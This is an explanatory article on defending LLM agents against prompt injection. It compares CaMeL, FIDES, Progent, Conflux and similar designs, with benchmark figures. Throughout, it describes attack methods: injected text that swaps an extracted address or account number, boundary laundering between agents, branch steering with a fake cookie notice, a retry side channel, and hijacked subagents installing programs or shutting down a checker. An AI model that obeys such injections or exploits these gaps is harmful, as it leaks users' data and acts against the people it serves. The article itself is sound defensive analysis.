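An attacker who controls only untrusted text therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. On a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks against an ordinary GPT-4 Turbo agent succeeded 28.7% of the time, or 44.5% with stronger wording. None succeeded against f-secure with any of four models. However, the proof holds only if text is correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted. In the tests, mail from colleagues counted as trusted, so a worm sent by a colleague's infected assistant would presumably reach the planner.

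### How CaMeL handles an email

An attacker who can change a value that the plan uses may not need to change the plan itself. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified this flaw in the dual-model design and introduced a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

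At the building firm, the manager might ask CaMeL to send the delivery schedule to the contact named in the roofing supplier's latest email. The planner sees her request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. From these it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="roofing supplier")
address = quarantined_model("Find the contact's address", email)
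schedule = read_file("delivery schedule")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=schedule)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and records that it came from outside the firm.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. An injection could make the model return the attacker's address, but the model can't call a tool or add a line to the program.
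3. It stores the address and records that it came from the email.
4. It reads the schedule and attaches a capability, which is a grant that travels with a value and states what may be done with it. In this case, only the firm's staff and listed suppliers may receive the file.
5. Before sending anything, it checks the call against the firm's policy. If the address belongs to a listed supplier, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, it blocks the call or asks the manager.

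The last step is how CaMeL deals with the flaw, because the interpreter still has a record of where the address came from when the program tries to use it. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries about leaving this to users, and that users may approve every request because the system asks too often.

Finding an address is easier than writing the program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the firm's own computers. The company that supplies the planner would then never see the firm's mail.

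### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee formally. The user's request and other trusted information determine a program, and the agent can make only the calls that this program allows. Untrusted text can't add calls or reorder the planned ones. It can influence which branch runs only if the planner wrote branches that depend on it.

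Separating the model that plans from the model that reads stops a large share of the attacks in AgentDojo. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that would not appear in a program written for the user's task. In the other 47, the program might already contain everything the attacker needs, so the outcome depends on the values and the policies.

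If the user's request is very broad, the guarantee can offer almost no protection. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Two attacks succeeded this way. The guarantee technically held, because the program made only calls that the planner had written. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in their tests.

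### False values and misleading text

If the manager asks CaMeL to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the planner writes a program that reads the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment. A forged invoice could supply a false account number. A policy that allows payments only to approved accounts would block that payment, but it wouldn't detect an inflated amount on an invoice from a real supplier. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that forged data instead of giving instructions still succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL.

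Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own tests on AgentDojo, and Garby and colleagues explain both. In the one that would matter in practice, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document whose contents the attacker had replaced. CaMeL's designers consider such cases outside the threats it's meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching test counted the quotation as a successful attack.

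Text that the assistant displays can also mislead the user. Willison pointed out in 2023 that a hijacked quarantined model could scramble private data into an unreadable string and tell the user to paste it into a website. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which a summary of a document repeats a hidden instruction to forward the document to a certain address. The assistant makes no unplanned tool call, but the user might follow the instruction. The paper suggests checking the assistant's answers for such instructions before showing them, which brings back the uncertain kind of filter that CaMeL was designed to avoid.

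The planner also trusts everything in the user's request. If the manager copies a paragraph from a stranger's web page into her request, any injection in that paragraph goes straight to the planner.

### What a new source adds

As an ordinary agent, the firm's assistant had fifteen source-sink pairs after it connected to the bank. With CaMeL, only the sources and sinks in the current program matter. The program that sends the delivery schedule reads one outside email and has one sink, the mail tool, so it has one pair. Connecting to the bank didn't add another, because an email can't add a payment to a program that doesn't contain one.

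A new source can therefore introduce false values into the programs that read it, but it gives an attacker no new way to trigger unplanned actions. If a program reads ten invoices and pays each one, a false account number could enter in ten places. This exposure grows linearly with the number of items each task reads and doesn't depend on how many tools the firm has installed.

Tool descriptions are an exception. The planner needs them to write a program, and Peters-Gill and colleagues count them as trusted information in their guarantee. A poisoned description could therefore influence the program. CaMeL's descriptions also have to be longer than usual because they must specify the exact format of each tool's output. The planner writes code to handle that output before it exists. A firm that uses CaMeL would still have to inspect each server it connects, so this part of its exposure grows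 with the number of tools.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

The guarantee can also fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team with a coordinator, one agent that searched a database of job applicants, and another that sent notifications. Each ran its own copy of CaMeL without policies. The user asked the team to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

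The injection did not change the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore read the injection and added a line that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handles as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next.

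They prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted text. They assume only that users can make ordinary requests, such as passing the result of one tool to another. The building firm would face the problem as soon as its protected mail assistant wrote to its protected bookkeeping agent.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and values from tools, which the planner can use by name but never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each value keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. An outsider's text therefore stays untrusted however many agents handle it, so extra hops no longer multiply the attack surface for unplanned actions.

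Across five models with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate copies used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without any protection, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The proof is better evidence than the test, but it covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. It doesn't cover agents that write to each other freely or share storage, so the building firm's shared folder would still be a problem.

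### The cost in completed tasks

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in its first published results. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median task.

CaMeL seems to lower task completion less for stronger models. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. They ran these tests without policies, but turning policies on cut the number of completed tasks by almost half in Garby and colleagues' tests on banking tasks.

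Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only follow a branch already in the program. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program then used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch.

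The manager's request to answer whatever is routine in the overnight mail is hard to plan for without reading the mail. The planner could write branches for quotes, appointments and copies of invoices, and have the quarantined model sort the messages into these categories. If a customer asked to move a delivery to another site, no branch would fit and the message would have to wait for the manager. An ordinary agent might check the delivery schedule and reply, but its freedom to choose actions after reading a message also lets it obey an injection.

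### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking seem especially unsuited to a fixed plan, because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program in advance, with branches for the situations it expected. In each cycle of the program, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined model checks whether a predicted condition is true, such as whether the login page is open, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

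These programs contain about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches in those for AgentDojo. About half of their parts are fallbacks that don't run. The extra branches helped a small vision model called UI-TARS complete more tasks. Within three attempts, it completed 58% of a set of 60 tasks with the new planning method, compared with 18% without it.

The main results come from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. Foerster and colleagues tested each vision model on the tasks that it had completed without the defence:

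| Vision model | Tasks | Completed on the first attempt | Completed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 42% | 65% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28% | 57% |

With Claude, the defended agent is reported to retain up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. A user normally wants the first attempt to work, and on that attempt the agent kept only 28% of what Claude could do without the defence.

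They also report that the design improves the results of small models by up to 19%, but that figure compares three attempts by the defended UI-TARS agent with the undefended model's basic score. On the first attempt, the defended agent completed 51 of the 339 tasks that a program could grade, while the undefended model's score works out at 60. On a single try, the design therefore lowered the small model's score by a relatively small amount rather than improving it.

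On the 60 tasks that undefended UI-TARS could do, the three vision models had success rates within about three percentage points of each other after five attempts. The choice of planner mattered more. GPT-5 was the best of the nine planners, and results may improve as planners do. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. A version based on a related system, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

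The remaining weakness is branch steering, Foerster and colleagues' term for deceiving the vision model so that the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. Most programs for web tasks include a branch that closes cookie notices. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The vision model returned the advertisement's position, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site using only actions in the program.

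Policies are little help here because the same click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on where it lands. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but their attacks got past both checks. A program with more branches also gives an attacker more ready-made paths, so the fallbacks that make the design usable probably also make it easier to steer. An attacker may still have to deceive the vision model several times in a row to reach a dangerous branch.

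### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is one of several designs that give up some flexibility for security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security with current models.

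| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that aren't on the list, and any response to the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of calls before it reads anything | Calls whose need appears only during the task |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be split by document |
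| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by variable name | Plans that depend on the meaning of the text |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Steps that the planner can't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request |

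Map-reduce shows most clearly how this separation limits the growth of the attack surface. Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices from a folder and email them to an accountant. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be mistaken for an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files, so a hundred malicious files could cause at most a hundred such mistakes.

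Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. If a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words, so they can't influence the quote.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little by planning in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. This holds for requests such as telling regular contacts about a holiday, but less so for the building firm, where customers' messages determine much of the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a quarantined model can hide private data in a reply it drafts, for instance in invisible characters, even though it can't send the reply itself.

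### Use in products

Google's Chrome browser uses a partial version of this idea in production. Google says that Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the agent's proposed actions, was partly inspired by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. But Chrome's main planning model still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it "inherently vulnerable" to injections. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about each proposed action and vetoes those that don't fit the user's goal.

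This arrangement lets the agent react to what it finds on a page, which CaMeL's planner can't do. But it loses CaMeL's guarantee, because an injection can still make the main model propose an unplanned action. Whether that action goes ahead depends partly on the critic's judgement.

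## How do data labels and scoped permissions limit the damage?

Ordinary software can also check an agent that chooses its actions as it reads. It can label the agent's data by source and block actions that depend on the wrong source, or it can allow only tool calls on a list. These checks run outside the model, so persuasive wording has no effect on them, but they can still fail if a label or list is wrong.

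### How labels combine

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and passes that label on to everything a program derives from the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each FIDES label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data and lists the people who may read it.

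When a program derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it combines their labels with an operation called a join:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

A result that combines two inputs is untrusted if either input is, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Suppose the building firm's manager, bookkeeper and foreman may read the delivery schedule, while the manager, bookkeeper and accountant may read the price list. Only the manager and the bookkeeper may read a summary of both. If the summary also draws on an untrusted source, such as a customer's email, it becomes untrusted.

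A language model's answer can depend on anything in its context, and software can't reliably tell which parts mattered. FIDES therefore gives each answer the combined label of the whole context. Before the agent calls a tool, the program applies one or both of these rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, requires a trusted context and trusted arguments.
- A message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything it contains.

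The reading rule limits the harm from an injection, though the injection can still steer the agent. A hijacked assistant could send the delivery schedule only to people already allowed to see it. For some tools, a call needs to pass only one of the two rules. If the context contains nothing untrusted, the manager presumably meant to send the file, so the program lets her share it with someone new.

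### The cost of each new source

A single untrusted item in the context makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. If each of $n$ sources independently has a chance $u$ of bringing untrusted text into a task, the share of tasks that stay clean is

$$(1-u)^n$$

With $u = 0.1$, 59% of tasks stay clean with five sources, 35% with ten and only 12% with twenty, so an assistant with twenty sources could make a payment without special approval in about one task in eight. This restriction applies even if nobody attacks the firm, because the program blocks legitimate actions too. If untrusted text from different sources tends to arrive in the same tasks, more tasks stay clean, up to 90%.

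Costa and colleagues tested how labels and checks affect task completion by adding them to an ordinary GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. The share of tasks it completed fell from 99% to 38% in the banking setting, from 93% to 20% in Slack and from 75% to 37% in the office suite. It did not fall for travel tasks, because many of the travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal nothing private.

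### Keeping values in variables

FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted values in variables outside the context. As in CaMeL, the planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. But FIDES hides only the values that would change the context's label, and its planner can choose each step after seeing the trusted part of the last result.

A task that draws on twenty untrusted sources can then stay clean if the planner doesn't need to read them to decide what to do. But in about a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent finds. The share ranges from 5% in the office suite to 44% in banking.

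For such tasks, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer in a restricted form. If the manager asks the assistant to book any meetings requested in her mail, the quarantined model first checks whether an email contains such a request, and the planner sees only a yes or no. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

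FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. Twenty yes-or-no answers could together select one of about a million combinations, so a policy that checks each answer separately may allow more influence than its author intended. The planner can also open a variable and read all of it, but this makes the context untrusted.

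In the GPT-4o tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. Hiding values in variables reduced this to 21, and adding checks on actions stopped the rest. With the checks on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the setting. On average, that was 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with the same checks. The advantage grew to 16 points with o1, an early reasoning model.

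In the test, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were guaranteed to match the attacks. A firm would have no list of attacks to work from and would have to decide for itself which fields strangers can influence. This is one of the hardest parts of using labels, and the test avoided it.

### Leaks that labels miss

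FIDES tracks the data that an agent passes along, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent sends payment reminders only to customers who owe money, a reminder reveals a debt even if it mentions no amount. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

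Some leaks are harder to notice because they depend on a step that doesn't run. Garby and colleagues show how a program in CaMeL's restricted Python can reveal whether a customer's balance is high. The program starts with a public variable set to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. It uses an intermediate variable so that this change doesn't depend directly on the balance. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never marks the public variable as secret. A later line can then send out its value, which reveals that the balance is high.

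They found another leak in the code around the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt reveals at most one bit this way, but the retry loop doesn't track labels, so an adaptive attacker could extract a whole secret through repeated attempts.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. Every value has a label, and every step of a program passes labels on. They used the proof checker Lean to prove a property called noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Roughly, private data can't change the probability of any public result, and untrusted data can't change the probability of any trusted one. The theorem doesn't cover what an observer could learn from a program that never finishes.

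Programmers can still make exceptions in LLMbda, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can search for. An agent built in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With LLMbda's tracking always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies switched off. Strict labels may therefore reduce task completion less than CaMeL's results suggest, at least for banking tasks.

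### Rules on tools and arguments

A developer can also limit an agent without labelling any data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes the list from the user's request before it sees any outside text. If the manager asks the assistant to send the delivery schedule to the roofing supplier, the list might allow the assistant to read only that file and send messages only to that address. The program blocks every call the list doesn't permit, so an injection can't make the assistant open the customer list.

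These scoped permissions may have to change during a task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it has to summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack. The model then proposes a new list, and a solver, which is software that settles logical questions, compares it with the old one. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that a policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

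$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. An injection may lead the model to propose a dangerous permission, but the agent doesn't get it until a person or a preset rule approves it. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

Attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. In another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed nearly as many tasks with Progent as without it. Because the simulated user approved every request, these results are weak evidence about the approval step. They mainly show that the model seldom wrote a list that allowed the attack. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the researchers kept the first list throughout the task, and zero when a person reviewed every list and every added permission.

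Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team of one coordinator and six specialist agents, with a single list for the whole team. It stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked without it. Because the list applied to every agent, a hijacked agent couldn't get around it by asking another agent to make a forbidden call. Progent can also give each agent its own list, which suits teams whose agents work for different people.

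Progent checks what a call contains but not where its values came from, so a false amount on an invoice may pass, as it could with CaMeL. Progent is not meant to stop an attacker who can reach their goal through permitted calls.

### Permissions of everyone who influenced an action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, combine labels with the permissions that an organisation has already given its staff. Conflux records everyone whose text influenced an action, and allows the action only if each of them could have performed it personally. If $I$ is the set of people who influenced the agent and $P(u)$ is the set of actions that person $u$ may perform, the agent may perform only

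$$\bigcap_{u \in I} P(u)$$

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to update a customer's record from the foreman's report. Conflux allows the update if both the manager and the foreman have permission to edit that record. If a stranger's email also influenced the assistant, Conflux blocks the update, because the stranger doesn't have that permission.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a defence needs this kind of record. Suppose an agent reads the same words twice, once from a colleague who is allowed to order a payment and once from an attacker who isn't. A deterministic defence based only on the words must give the same result both times, so it either allows the attacker's payment or blocks the colleague's.

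Each additional person who influences the agent can remove permissions but never add any. A new source therefore can't expand what a hijacked agent is allowed to do, although it may prevent the agent from finishing its work. The order of steps also matters, because the assistant could update the record before reading the stranger's email but not after.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule holds even if the model obeys every injection, as long as five conditions are met:

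- The program checks every action.
- Text keeps the record of its authors wherever it goes.
- The set of people who influenced the action is known and isn't empty.
- The permissions are current when the action runs.
- The action that runs is exactly the one the program approved.

The record of authors is the hardest condition to meet, because it has to cover everything that influenced the model, including any program that decides which messages the model receives. There is little evidence from use so far. The AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't show Conflux stopping a harmful action. Its designers also make no claim about how many tasks an agent would still complete under it.

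### Splitting one agent into four

Scoped permissions can slow the growth of the attack surface. An agent with 12 sources and 12 sinks has $12 \times 12 = 144$ source-sink pairs. If a developer divides the sources and sinks among four agents, giving each agent three of each, every agent has nine pairs and the team has 36, a quarter as many.

This works only if the agents exchange nothing but checked, typed values, such as a date, an amount or a choice from a fixed list. If one agent can send free text to another, an injection from any of the sender's three sources may reach any of the receiver's three sinks, which adds nine pairs. Because agents can pass text on, a few links can undo the whole division:

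| Links that carry free text | Source-sink pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| One link from one agent to another | 45 |
| A one-way chain through all four agents | 90 |
| A one-way loop through all four agents | 144 |
| A folder that all four can read and write | 144 |

The loop has only four of the twelve possible links. A developer who removes most of a team's links may therefore gain nothing if the remaining links form a loop.

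Dividing sources and sinks among agents slows the growth in pairs most if each agent stays small. If a single agent doubles to 24 sources and 24 sinks, its pairs quadruple to 576. If a developer instead expands a team of four agents to eight of the same size, the pairs only double, from 36 to 72, because the count grows linearly at nine pairs per agent. But if the original four agents each double in size, the pairs quadruple from 36 to 144.

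Typed values can still be false, but if a payments agent accepts only an amount from the mail agent and takes the payee from the firm's own records, the mail agent can't tell it to pay someone else. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, also suggests that separate memories and privileges may be a more lasting defence than filtering prompts alone.

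### Subagents that inherit too much

Some frameworks undermine this division when an agent creates subagents. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined the open-source frameworks OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Agent Zero. In OpenClaw, a subagent with its own continuing conversation could receive its parent's entire context. The researchers told a main agent to read out a file whenever a user mentioned a certain word, then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. The subagent also followed the rule, although nobody had given it that instruction. An injection in the parent's context could spread to a subagent in the same way, without being sent in a message.

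OpenClaw's subagents also received nearly all available tools by default, including one that runs commands. In another test, a subagent created for an unrelated purpose installed a program that ran whenever the user logged in. If an agent with 144 source-sink pairs creates four subagents that inherit everything, five agents have all 144 pairs, and an injection the parent has already read is in all five contexts.

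Removing an injection from a parent agent doesn't necessarily remove it from a subagent, which works from a copy made when it was created. Cai and colleagues also got one subagent to shut down another that it had no authority over. An attacker could use this to stop an agent that checks the others' work.

These weaknesses appeared with models from all five additional suppliers tested, which suggests that the framework causes them. Hermes Agent and Agent Zero start subagents from a shorter description of their role, so the subagents inherit less. But neither restricts a subagent's tools based on its role.

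Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry. When an agent creates a subagent, it registers the tools the subagent's role requires. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and a parent can't grant a permission it doesn't have. Software outside the model checks every tool call against the registry. With these limits, four subagents could have 36 pairs between them, but the parent would keep its 144 unless the developer restricted it too.

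Cai and colleagues add two controls on memory. The framework would divide the parent's memory into labelled segments and copy only those that a subagent's role allows. It would also keep a log of later corrections, which each subagent would check before using anything it inherited. They explain how these measures would have stopped their attacks but report no tests of them. The log would be safer if software enforced the check, since a hijacked subagent might skip it.

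### Stored text that the agent reads again

A persistent carrier can bring an injection back long after the task that saved it. AgentWorm's sandbox prevented this by discarding all file changes at the end of each session. RTW-A, the defence proposed by Zha and Wang, lets files survive but controls how they return to an agent's context. It has four main rules:

- **Core instructions:** The agent can't edit the files that define its identity and policies. They change only through a trusted update from outside.
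- **Ordinary files:** If a file may contain an attacker's text, the program won't load it into the context of an agent that can still take high-risk actions. Other software may still check or compile the file.
- **Memory:** New notes wait in a separate store. The program moves a note into trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source, scope, level of authority and expiry date, which excludes free-form instructions.
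- **Outside text:** After the agent reads a web page or a message from outside, the program blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and writing to trusted memory. An agent that has read outside text can still summarise it or save a report, but the report is labelled untrusted.

Zha and Wang prove that under these rules an attacker's text can't complete the sequence $W(f) \prec R(f) \prec A$, in which an agent saves the text, reads it again and then takes a harmful action. The proof has two cases. If the text comes back from a file, the program refuses to load it. If it arrives directly from outside, the agent can read it but can't take a high-risk action afterwards. The result holds for any number of agents and files, so a longer chain doesn't help a worm.

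The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The program intercepts every high-risk action and every read that brings stored text into a context.
- Labels survive between sessions and stay with a file when somebody renames it.
- The system starts with a correct separation of verified files from outside material.
- Only a mechanism outside the model can remove an untrusted label.
- Everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text counts as untrusted.

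The proof also assumes that high-risk actions are blocked, but the working rules let a person approve them, so a user who approves a message containing a worm would let it spread. Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of their three frameworks, where it stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated and ordinary work continued. They give no figures for completed tasks or delays. RTW-A could be a heavy burden for the building firm, because its assistant reads outside mail all day and would need approval for nearly every reply.

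### An attacker who knows the defence

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that made many filters look safer than they were. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with an adaptive attack on the model that writes its permission lists, the only part of Progent that an injection can influence. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for both the agent and the list-writing model, and repeated the study three times.

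| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often against Progent than the standard one did. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack may have been less persuasive to the agent itself, so the lower rate doesn't show that Progent is stronger against attackers who know about it. Some attacks still succeeded in both tests. The averages include office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a defence.

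The agent completed about 40% fewer tasks with Progent than without it. All of the loss came from the Slack and office tasks, while banking tasks were unaffected. The defended agent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so the small model's permission lists may account for much of the difference.

Narisetty and colleagues write that nobody has yet run a comparable independent test of CaMeL and FIDES, and that CaMeL's designers demonstrated side channels in their own system.

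### Mistakes in policies and approvals

All of these designs depend on correct labels or rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that existing work offers ways to enforce a policy but doesn't solve the problem of writing one. A rule can let attacks through if it is too loose or block ordinary work if it is too strict. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES as released treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a forgotten label creates a gap that may go unnoticed.

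Even careful people can write the wrong rule. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded. Conflux uses the organisation's existing permissions instead of a separate set of rules, so it also inherits any mistakes in them. Many firms probably have former employees or shared accounts with more access than they need.

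When a policy blocks a useful action, the program usually asks the user to approve it. Too many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people agree without reading. Labels can reduce these requests, because the program has to ask only about actions that break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts the approvals needed in AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The paper's system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can choose steps that need no approval.

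| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and FIDES needed 37, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also adapted Prudentia to a web browser by treating a site's buttons as trusted and its users' posts as untrusted. This version stopped every attack in 84 test cases and needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, which the agent could do without reading the post.

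Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user about data instead of actions. Suppose the manager forwards an email with ten jobs for the assistant. If the assistant reads it as untrusted text, she may have to approve ten actions. If she first confirms that the email is safe, the program marks it as trusted and the assistant can do all ten jobs without asking again. But if she overlooks an injection in the email, the assistant will read that as trusted text too, and the program won't ask her about the actions that follow.
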